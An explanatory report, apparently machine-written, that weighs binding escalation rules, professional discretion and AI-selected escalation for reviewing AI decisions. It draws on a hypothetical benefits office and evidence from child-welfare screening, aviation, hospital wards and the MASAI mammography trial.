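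Numerical thresholds need more care because the drafter has to choose the quantity, the comparison and the limit, and decide what happens when a case falls exactly on the limit. One hospital's *Hematology Autoverification Policy* stops the release of a platelet count that has changed by 50% since the patient's previous test, which leaves it unclear whether 49.8% should be rounded up. Rimac and colleagues advise testing every limit with values above it, below it and exactly at it. Drafters can base the limit on past cases. Gao and colleagues started with the range that contained 99% of their patients' results, then asked specialists to review it. An office could also base its threshold on the AI system's confidence score, if that score predicts errors well.

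Disagreement triggers appear in some evaluations of AI, though not in everyday casework. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), two physicians independently reviewed possible gaps in AI-assisted treatment plans, and a third took every case on which they disagreed. The third physician could see the earlier opinions, so the third review was not independent. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, sends a case to a human when the AI models that grade it reach "materially different outcomes". A workplace rule would have to define "materially". A disagreement trigger also can't catch an error that both assessments share, so the benefits office should have its caseworker calculate the income before she sees the system's figure.

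People can spot missing or conflicting data without knowing the right answer. Rimac and colleagues would hold any result that arrives without the patient's age and sex, since the normal range often depends on them. Çinpolat's system holds a result if direct bilirubin exceeds total bilirubin. Direct bilirubin is part of the total, so at least one measurement must be wrong.

Random sampling selects cases whether or not they show signs of trouble, so it can find kinds of error that nobody anticipated, but it finds them slowly. In the benefits office, a one-in-50 sample would send the panel 20 cases a day, and on average one of them would be wrong. The sample is more useful for measuring the system's error rate. After 20 working days the panel would have checked 400 cases and found about 20 errors, enough to put the rate somewhere between 3% and 7%.

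However, small samples can be falsely reassuring. In a study by Gao and colleagues, senior technologists checked 151 of 4,540 automatically passed results, or one in 30, and found no errors. A clean sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%, or up to about 90 wrong results among the 4,540.

### One rule, drafted badly and well

Suppose the benefits office wants to catch cases like the cook's, in which one unusual payslip distorts the income figure. A bad version of the rule might read:

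"Staff must escalate recommendations where the income evidence looks significantly inconsistent, and should do so promptly where appropriate."

A better one would be:

"If any payslip in the assessment period is missing, or differs by more than 25% from the average of the others, the caseworker must send the claim to the senior panel the same day, before accepting or overriding the recommendation. She must record which condition applied. The panel must decide within two working days. Until then, the office sends no refusal letter and continues any existing payments. This rule takes priority over daily case targets."

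Both versions contain the word "must", but only the second is binding in practice. Caseworkers can disagree about what "looks significantly inconsistent", and "where appropriate" leaves the decision to them. If the cook's March payslip is 60% above the average of the others, an auditor can confirm by arithmetic that the second rule applied. The second version also specifies who receives the case, when they must answer and what happens to the cook's money meanwhile. Its drawbacks are that a seasonal worker would trigger it constantly and that the comparison needs at least two payslips.

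Hospitals have also had to define precisely what counts as telling someone. *When to Notify An Attending* requires UCSF's residents to call the attending directly or make sure somebody else has, which guards against each doctor assuming that another one called. Penn Medicine's *housestaff escalation protocol* sets a deadline, usually one hour, day or night, and separately lists the events that require immediate notification. *When Should a Surgical Resident Call an Attending Surgeon?* describes how one surgical department surveyed 16 residents and 16 attendings about 34 situations and turned their answers into two lists, "must leave message" and "must speak to directly". Such a survey also shows the drafter where juniors and seniors disagree, which is where a general permission is likely to produce the most varied behaviour.

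### Two instructions over Überlingen

The clause about daily targets in the better rule is useful because a binding instruction can fail when it does not clearly take priority over a competing one, as a collision in 2002 showed.

On the night of 1 July, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft. When a collision may be about 35 seconds away, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend that it coordinates with the other aircraft. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an air traffic controller working alone in Zurich told the Bashkirian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Bashkirian copilot pointed out the conflict,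 but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

Investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control in one passage but instructed pilots in another to follow it even when it contradicted the controller. The DHL manual clearly gave TCAS priority. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier, when the crew of a Boeing 747 obeyed a controller and descended despite a TCAS command to climb.

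International rules that applied from November 2003 stressed that pilots should follow a resolution advisory from their collision avoidance system (ACAS). The UK CAA's current *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must notify the controller as soon as their workload permits. Once they report an advisory, the controller must not try to alter their flight path until they report that they are clear of the conflict, so both pilots and controllers know which instruction takes priority.

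Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. Such exceptions tend to grow. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, warned in *ACAS II* (2020) that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because they could see the other aircraft. It wanted that wording removed, since the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the alert.

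Offices can borrow the aviation rule's ranking of instructions. A caseworker who must both escalate doubtful claims and close 50 files will probably follow whichever order her manager checks every evening, unless somebody ranks them. The aviation rule isn't itself an escalation rule. Escalation means consulting someone, whereas a pilot who stopped to consult the controller would use up the seconds she needs to avoid the collision. The rule also obliges people to obey a machine, which would be a terrible policy for benefits software that makes 50 mistakes a day.

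### Failures that nobody listed

The main objection to binding triggers is that a list covers only the failures its writers foresaw. The aviation rule, for example, got its clear wording only after the collision. Suppose the benefits office adopts the payslip rule, which sends 40 claims a day to the panel, including 15 of the 50 errors. A random sample fills the panel's other 20 places and finds, on average, less than one more error. More than 30 wrong recommendations still take effect each day without anyone breaking a rule. If the software then starts confusing claimants who have the same name, the payslips may look regular, and no condition will apply.

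The office could lengthen the list, but staff can apply only so many conditions. The laboratory system in *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination* had 359 rules for 60 tests. Software can check them all for every report, but a caseworker with ten minutes per file can't, which is a good reason for the surgical card to stop at 15 situations. A list may also lead staff to assume that anything missing from it can wait. Upstate Medical University's *calling your supervisor* addresses this by stating that its examples are not exhaustive, but that can't make it compulsory to call about an unlisted event.

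Defenders of binding rules reply that staff concern can be one of the triggers. Under the Harvard guidelines, according to MDedge, a surgical trainee's concern is enough to require a call, and so is a request from a nurse or another physician. Under a similar rule, a caseworker who noticed that the software had mixed up two claimants would have to escalate, even though nobody had thought of that failure when writing the rule.

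Making concern a trigger for escalation works well when someone notices the problem. But like "You must escalate if unsure", it can't be checked, and it doesn't catch errors that worry nobody. Because the other triggers still apply, adding concern to the list does little harm unless staff use it so often that the panel can't keep up.

The nurse's request is the better-drafted of the two items because someone other than the resident knows she made it, and the resident has to call whether or not he agrees. The benefits office could copy it by requiring escalation whenever a colleague or the claimant asks for a second look before the decision takes effect. If the cook rings to explain that the March payment was arrears and asks for someone else to check, her claim would go to the panel even if the caseworker doesn't believe her.

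## The case for professional discretion

Suppose the caseworker has handled claims from several of the cook's colleagues and knows that their employer pays arrears every March. She can tell at once that the recommendation to refuse is wrong. The software has no record of this pattern, and nobody drafting a list of triggers would have thought to include it. People who favour discretionary escalation argue that front-line staff often know things like this and can recognise a failure nobody has listed. They worry that staff given a fixed list will learn to check it and stop thinking about the case.

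The best-known evidence for professional discretion comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff often made sensible decisions even when their software displayed the wrong score. That evidence is mostly about overriding an algorithm, while the evidence on discretionary escalation comes from hospital wards.

### Why rules run out

The theory behind the argument predates workplace AI. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what they receive. He argued that these employees' everyday decisions effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended. In his view, managers can't remove this discretion because some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. A police officer can't carry a manual on how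 to intervene in a hostile encounter. Other tasks require a person to observe and judge another person. The public wants judges to be impartial, but it also wants them to consider an offender's circumstances.

Lipsky also thought that adding rules could weaken control. Regulations in welfare departments were so long, contradictory and changeable that staff could apply them only selectively, which gave staff discretion over which rules to apply.

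Rules can also lead staff to disguise their judgement. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Few patients in this pre-admission category ever entered hospital, and Lipsky inferred that doctors were using it to treat people who needed care but not a bed. When the hospitals introduced an outpatient programme, the number of pre-admission patients at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. The doctors may have been right about what their patients needed, but the records gave a false reason for the treatment. Similarly, if a caseworker has to tick "missing payslip" to get a strange case to the panel, the office won't learn what was strange about it, whereas under a general permission she can write down the real reason.

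Lipsky did not think more discretion was always better. He described reformers as limiting it at some times and widening it at others as they sought to balance flexibility and impartiality. His theory explains why discretion survives, but that does not settle whether staff use it well.

### The Allegheny screening score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in the county's records, and recommends either an investigation or dismissal. The law requires staff to investigate some allegations, such as bodily injury and sexual abuse, so they have discretion only over the rest.

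The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates its score from hundreds of items in those records, covering past contact with child welfare services, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. In the original version, one model estimated each child's chance of being removed from home, and another estimated the chance of another report about the child. The software converted each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest number that any child received from either model.

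A report with a removal score of 18 or more was labeled "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still dismiss it if a supervisor approved. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched the staff at work. Their paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describes supervisors as making the final decision on every report, with an extra override process for dismissing one that scored 18 or more.

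This procedure is binding and has an observable trigger, but it requires additional approval only when a family's score is high and a member of staff disagrees with it. It makes it harder to dismiss a high-scoring family but no harder to investigate a low-scoring one, which makes sense if the county thinks a missed case of abuse is much worse than a needless visit.

Staff and supervisors used their freedom to depart from the mandatory labels, following 61% of them between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

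The county has since changed the tool, and the score now predicts only removal (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is dismissal. Supervisors can override either default. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it can't influence the investigator's conclusions.

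### When the displayed scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were returning zeros even when a family had a record. The software therefore left out parts of some families' histories and showed the wrong scores for them. Staff could still open the original records, which were correct.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to find out whether staff simply followed the score. They recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score on the screen. They left out reports with no score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports. They also compared decisions from August 2016 to December 2017 with those from the 19 months before the launch.

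Staff paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the rate for reports whose recalculated score met the mandatory threshold rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff were also good at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. For reports that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

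Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that displayed the mandatory label by mistake, which is lower than the 66% for all reports with the label but still more than half.

"Wrong" in this study means different from the model's recalculated score, which could itself be wrong about the child. The study also does not show that anyone noticed the fault. Staff may have formed their own view from the call and the records, and given the score little weight. The result is still useful to the case for discretion, because staff who read the records had some protection against a fault that nobody had foreseen. A rule that sent every score of 18 or more to a supervisor would have missed families whose scores fell below 18 only because data were missing.

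In a follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a regression that controlled for the recalculated score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual call worker. They again concluded that staff mostly overrode the tool appropriately, but they found slight automation bias where dismissal needed a supervisor's approval. When a mandatory label was wrongly missing, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower, other things being equal.

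They also warn that the fault did not affect families at random. In their data, families whose displayed score was too low had about 70% higher odds of an investigation than families with the same recalculated score and a correct display. A misleadingly low score is unlikely to have alarmed anybody, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. The apparent skill at resisting bad scores may partly have been a response to those differences.

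De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that seeing the original records probably helped the staff, as did having learned to screen reports before the score existed. Caseworkers in a benefits office might have neither advantage. If they see only the software's summary of the payslips, they will inherit any mistake in the summary. If they joined after the software arrived, they may never have practised working out a claim without it.

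Some evidence supports the worry about new staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool was introduced. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate in general, so the finding doesn't establish that their decisions were better. But it suggests that an organisation can't assume new staff will be as independent as their predecessors.

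### What staff know and the score leaves out

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny call screeners and four supervisors. The staff decided how much to rely on the score partly from context that the model did not capture. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who thought a ten-year-old prison sentence had nothing to do with a family's present situation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) describes a staff survey in which only half of the call screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. The doubters pointed out that it could not account for individual circumstances, such as services already helping a family.

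Workers can have less discretion in practice than they have formally. The county's 2024 review, drawing on the interviews, acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also didn't know which data the tool used, which made it hard to add information it lacked. Some reran it with slightly different information to find out what it used.

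The strongest result in favour of these workers concerns race. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions staff made with those the score alone would have produced. The score alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the score investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points, close to the 7.8-point gap before the tool was introduced. Staff therefore prevented the score from widening the gap, though they narrowed it only slightly from its earlier level.

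A narrower gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better, and the evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In Stapleton and colleagues' original analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff. After the county supplied corrected data, staff were 2 points more accurate than the score. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

### A trial with full discretion

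A randomised trial covering 4,681 children in Colorado offers better evidence on outcomes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar 1-to-20 score with teams of about five child-protection workers. Teams could consult the score only for randomly selected families. They chose whether to look at it, did so in at least 73% of decisions, and remained free to investigate whomever they liked.

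Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, on grounds other than a high score. Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, including those where the team's notes contained words such as "unclear" or "unknown". The designers had deliberately left the current allegation out of the score, so staff knew exactly what information they could add.

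Grimon and Mills then estimated whether a compulsory investigation for the highest scores would have helped, measuring harm with an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment. Teams without access to the score did not investigate some children with a score of 20 who later suffered serious harm. On average, the uninvestigated children with that score were almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the index, compared with only 0.1 when teams could see the score. A compulsory rule might therefore have been valuable when staff lacked the information, but would have added little once they had it. The evidence for the improvement among these children is fairly weak (*p* = 0.07). Staff in both arms of the trial had full discretion, so the trial did not test a compulsory rule and mainly shows the value of giving staff better information.

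How staff use such scores is less reassuring. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed team discussions of 207 reports in another Colorado county, soon after it introduced a score. Workers noticed very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and discounted scores that disagreed with their own assessment. Only two decisions changed because of a high score. Workers typically objected that the score relied too much on the past and lacked context. This objection may often have been correct, but it applies to every score the tool produces, so it does not help workers decide which ones to disregard.

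### When a nurse is worried

Hospitals provide evidence about escalation, though not of AI decisions. Many have a rapid response team that ward staff can call to a patient who is getting worse. The usual triggers are numerical, such as a heart rate above 130, but some hospitals also let nurses call because they are worried. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 25 early warning systems, seven of which included worry.

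Their own study examined 4,634 calls at a private hospital in São Paulo in 2021 and 2022:

| Reason for the call | Share of calls | Patients moved to intensive care | Patients given laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry alone | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Worry and abnormal vital signs | 39% | 37% | 59% |
| Abnormal vital signs alone | 34% | 50% | 43% |

AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of medical emergency team calls comparing subjective to "objective" call criteria* summarises a study of six Australian hospitals. Concern about the patient was the most common reason for calling the medical emergency team and contributed to about two-thirds of calls. Patients who prompted such concern generally had better outcomes.

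The lower rate of intensive care might mean that worried nurses called early enough to prevent a decline, but it might equally mean that their patients were less ill to begin with. Gentil and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that an observational study can't establish it.

The 40% in the top row is a more useful figure for judging discretion. These were about 500 patients who had none of the listed abnormalities when the nurse called but still needed intensive care. A purely numerical rule would have brought the team to them later, or perhaps not at all. The other 60% of worry-only patients stayed on the ward, but their nurses don't seem to have been calling about trivial problems, since about three-quarters of patients in every group received medication after the call.

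The data include only calls that somebody made, so they don't show how often a nurse felt worried and kept quiet, or how many patients deteriorated without worrying anyone. The ward also differs from the benefits office because a nurse can look at the patient, while a caseworker may have only the file that the software has already processed.

### When discretion adds error or bias

People with extra information don't always use it well. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could still hire applicants with worse results ahead of those with better ones. The managers who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made them because they knew something the test had missed, they should have hired at least as well as the other managers. The study measured overriding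 rather than escalation, and length of stay is only one sign of a good recruit, but it is the kind of outcome that employers use such tests to improve.

Fogliato and colleagues' review of research on pricing and stock control found that overriding an automated system often made results worse overall, but that store managers could improve on it by considering costs it left out, such as handling products in the shop. The hiring managers presumably had impressions of the applicants that the test didn't capture, but those impressions seem to have misled them. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, had the caller's actual allegation. So an organisation considering discretion needs to ask what information its staff have that the system lacks, and whether that information helps predict outcomes.

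Professionals with discretion can also treat similar people differently. Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found that the racial gap in incarceration widened after judges began to receive risk scores. One reason was that judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. Another was that judges, who had no duty to refer cases to anyone, overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff overrode the tool differently for different groups.

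In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from a negatively stereotyped group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually careful. Participants could accept or reject the advice, but not escalate the decision.

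Binding rules don't necessarily prevent favouritism. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects by offering each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many staff disliked the rule and wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, elderly poor white people. According to Lipsky, they told favoured applicants how to qualify for the rule's emergency exceptions, processed other applications routinely, and found the files they wanted when files were lost.

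None of these studies of bias measured escalation, which is safer than overriding in one respect. If a caseworker escalates a claim out of prejudice against the claimant, the panel can correct her before the decision takes effect, although the claimant may have to wait. But the panel can't correct a case it never receives. Suppose caseworkers escalate 8% of recommended refusals for claimants born in the country and 3% for claimants born abroad. No single file would reveal a problem, and the escalated cases might all look reasonable. The office would discover the difference only by comparing the two rates, and would then have to check whether the software made fewer mistakes about claimants born abroad.

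## The case for letting the AI system select the cases

If staff use their discretion unevenly and a fixed list covers only the failures its drafters foresaw, the benefits office could let the software select which cases go to the panel. Many AI systems can estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. The office would set a limit on that estimate, and the software would send every recommendation above it to the panel, whatever the caseworker thought.

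Formally this is a binding procedure with an observable trigger, since an auditor can look up the score. But the limit applies to an estimate rather than a fact on the file, such as a missing payslip. Supporters think using an estimate is the main advantage, because a score can combine dozens of weak signals, none of which would justify its own rule, and it covers every claim, including those nobody is worried about. Whether it works depends on how good the estimate is.

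### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. If the system has a chance *p* of being wrong about an item, accepting its answer costs *p* on average and rejecting it costs *c*, so the system should reject whenever *p* is greater than *c*. This rule doesn't require an exact value of *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where any answer with more than an 80% chance of being right is acceptable, whether the chance is 88% or 96%.

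An office has to allow for reviewers who sometimes miss the error. Let *E* be the cost of a wrong decision, *C* the cost of a review and *s* the share of errors that a review corrects. If the office lets an output through, the expected cost is *pE*. If it escalates, it pays for the review and still bears the errors that the panel fails to correct, which comes to *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*E*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

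*pE* > *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*E*

Taking *p*(1 − *s*)*E* from both sides leaves *psE* > *C*, so the office should escalate when

*p* > *C* / (*sE*)

Suppose a wrong decision costs 2,000 euros, a review costs 40 euros and the panel corrects 80% of the errors it sees. Escalating a claim then saves money on average if its chance of error is above 40 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 2.5%. For a claim with a 1% chance of error, letting it through costs 20 euros on average and escalating it costs 44. At 10%, letting it through costs 200 euros and escalating it costs 80.

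This agrees with the earlier formula, *N* / (*M* + *N*). A needless escalation wastes the 40 euros, and a missed one loses the 1,600 euros a review would have saved, minus its 40-euro cost. Both versions assume that the panel never turns a correct decision into a wrong one.

The software's average error rate is 5%, twice the threshold. If its scores did not separate risky claims from safe ones, the rule would send all 1,000 to the panel. The score is therefore useful mainly for finding claims that are safe enough to leave alone. Because there is room for only 60 cases a day, the office would in practice have to send the 60 riskiest. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the same shortage for AI agents whose questions all wait for one busy person.

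### Calibration and ranking

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, but in practice it must estimate them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly wrong. Newer versions also depend on accurate estimates. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an AI agent hands a task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough, and the mathematical limit on its losses depends on calibration.

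A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the outputs with a confidence score of 90% are correct. Suppose the benefits software sorts a day's recommendations into three groups. The table compares calibrated scores with scores that are too high:

| Recommendations | Wrong | Calibrated score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 12 (1.5%) | 98.5% | 99.5% |
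| 140 | 14 (10%) | 90% | 98% |
| 60 | 24 (40%) | 60% | 90% |

With calibrated scores and the 2.5% threshold, the office would escalate the groups of 140 and 60 cases, which together contain 38 of the 50 errors. With the overconfident scores, each case in the group of 140 seems to have only a 2% chance of error, so the office would not escalate that group. Reviewing it would have cost 5,600 euros and saved 22,400.

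Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. For the overconfident scores it is only 3.7 percentage points, because most claims fall in the top group, where the gap is small. An office that bought software based on that average could still lose money at the threshold.

The overconfident scores still put the groups in the right order, so the office could fix the rule by comparing scores with past results and learning to read 98% as 90%. This correction would not help if the scores ranked claims badly. Software that gave every claim a score of 95% would be perfectly calibrated, since 95% of its recommendations are correct, but its scores would not help the office choose which claims to escalate.

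The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both sets of scores in the table give 0.82. A panel that takes the 60 riskiest claims would receive the same 24 errors with either set of scores.

### Learning to defer

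The example so far assumes that the panel corrects the same share of errors in every kind of case, which isn't realistic. Suppose two claims each have a 10% chance of error. One depends on whether a payment was arrears, which the panel can settle by ringing the employer, so it corrects 90% of such errors. The other depends on earnings from a foreign company that nobody can reach, so the panel corrects only 10%. Escalating the arrears claim saves 180 euros on average and escalating the foreign one saves 20, but each review costs 40. Only the arrears claim is therefore worth escalating, even though the software's uncertainty is the same for both.

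Learning to defer builds this difference into the model's training. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method for training a model either to predict or to hand the case to a human expert. The model adapts to the particular expert so that the two together might do better than either alone. It might keep a hard case because the expert would do no better, and hand over a fairly easy one that the expert would almost certainly get right.

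This requires records of what the experts decided and whether they were right, and the records go out of date. If the panel's specialist in self-employment retires, a model trained on her decisions will keep sending those claims to colleagues who know less about them. Researchers are working on this problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). An office whose panel doesn't record its reasons or check its own results has little to train such a model on.

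### Guaranteeing an error rate

An office that distrusts its software's percentages can set the limit by trying different limits on cases with known answers. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. They used examples, usually 500, that people had already judged. Starting from a very strict confidence limit, they counted how often the model disagreed with people on the cases above it. They then calculated how high the true rate of disagreement might plausibly be, given the sample size. They lowered the limit step by step as long as this upper estimate stayed within the target rate.

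The allowance for luck matters because a small sample can be falsely reassuring, as with the Beijing laboratory's spot check. In a test on summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people and compared three ways of setting the limit over 1,000 runs:

| How the limit was set | Cases kept | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Trust GPT-4's own confidence of 90% or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
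| Lowest limit at which GPT-4 met the target on the examples | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Allow for luck, and use GPT-4 only when cheaper models are unsure | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method met the target Jung and colleagues had set, which was to succeed at least 90% of the time. GPT-4's stated confidence was too high, so they ran it five times, each time with examples from a different human judge, and averaged the results. This produced a low score when the runs disagreed, and it roughly halved the calibration error.

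To meet its guarantee, the method left 44% of the cases undecided. In an office those would go to people, and the benefits panel can take only 6%. An office can look for a compromise by plotting the error rate among the cases it keeps against the share it escalates, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls an error-reject curve. With the three groups above, the error rate is 5% if nothing is escalated. Escalating 60 claims lowers it to 2.8% among the rest, and escalating 200 lowers it to 1.5%.

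The guarantee also applies only to the average over the cases kept, not to any one claimant's case. It holds only if new cases resemble the ones the office used to set the limit. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this by setting the limit on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. They still met their targets more than 90% of the time. A change in the benefit rules would probably be a harder test.

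### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from a working service comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which software decided whether a second radiologist would read the scan.

In the procedure described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10 (7.2% of the total). The radiologists could see the score. On scans scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to view only after reading the scan unaided.

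The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported that result:

| | Software selects scans for a second reading | Two radiologists read every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
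| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit its designers had set in advance.

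The score directed the second readings to the scans where they were most useful. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covered about 40,000 women in the AI group. The 2,875 scans with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening detected, while the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 contained six.

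This is strong evidence that software can choose which scans a second person should read. It is weaker evidence that software can judge when it is likely to be wrong, because the MASAI score estimated the risk of cancer, not the risk of software error. The radiologists also saw the scores and marks while reading, so it is unknown how much of the extra detection came from selecting scans and how much from marking suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read each scan, so the equivalent in the benefits office would be a caseworker who properly examines all 1,000 claims, with the software choosing only which ones a second person also sees.

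The radiologists also kept considerable discretion. In both groups they could refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two colleagues, and did so for 3.8% of scans in the AI group and 3.7% in the other. They were supposed to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Hernström and colleagues consider this freedom to discard the software's findings important for limiting false alarms. The trial involved one screening programme, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with newer staff might not get the same result.

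The software can't direct a second reader to a cancer that it scores as low risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which used Norwegian screening data, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. A newer version gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on the interval cancers. Some of those may not have been visible on the scan. The MASAI team is checking which of the interval cancers in its own trial were visible in retrospect, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

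### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

The position is weakest where the software is both wrong and confident, because a wrong recommendation with a score of 99% never reaches the panel. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. One is ambiguity, where the evidence supports more than one answer, as with the cook's payslip. The other is novelty, where the case is unlike those in the training data, such as that of a claimant paid through an app that did not exist when the developers trained the software. An ambiguous case should get a low score, but a novel one may get a high score because the model had no training examples from which to learn that such cases are difficult.

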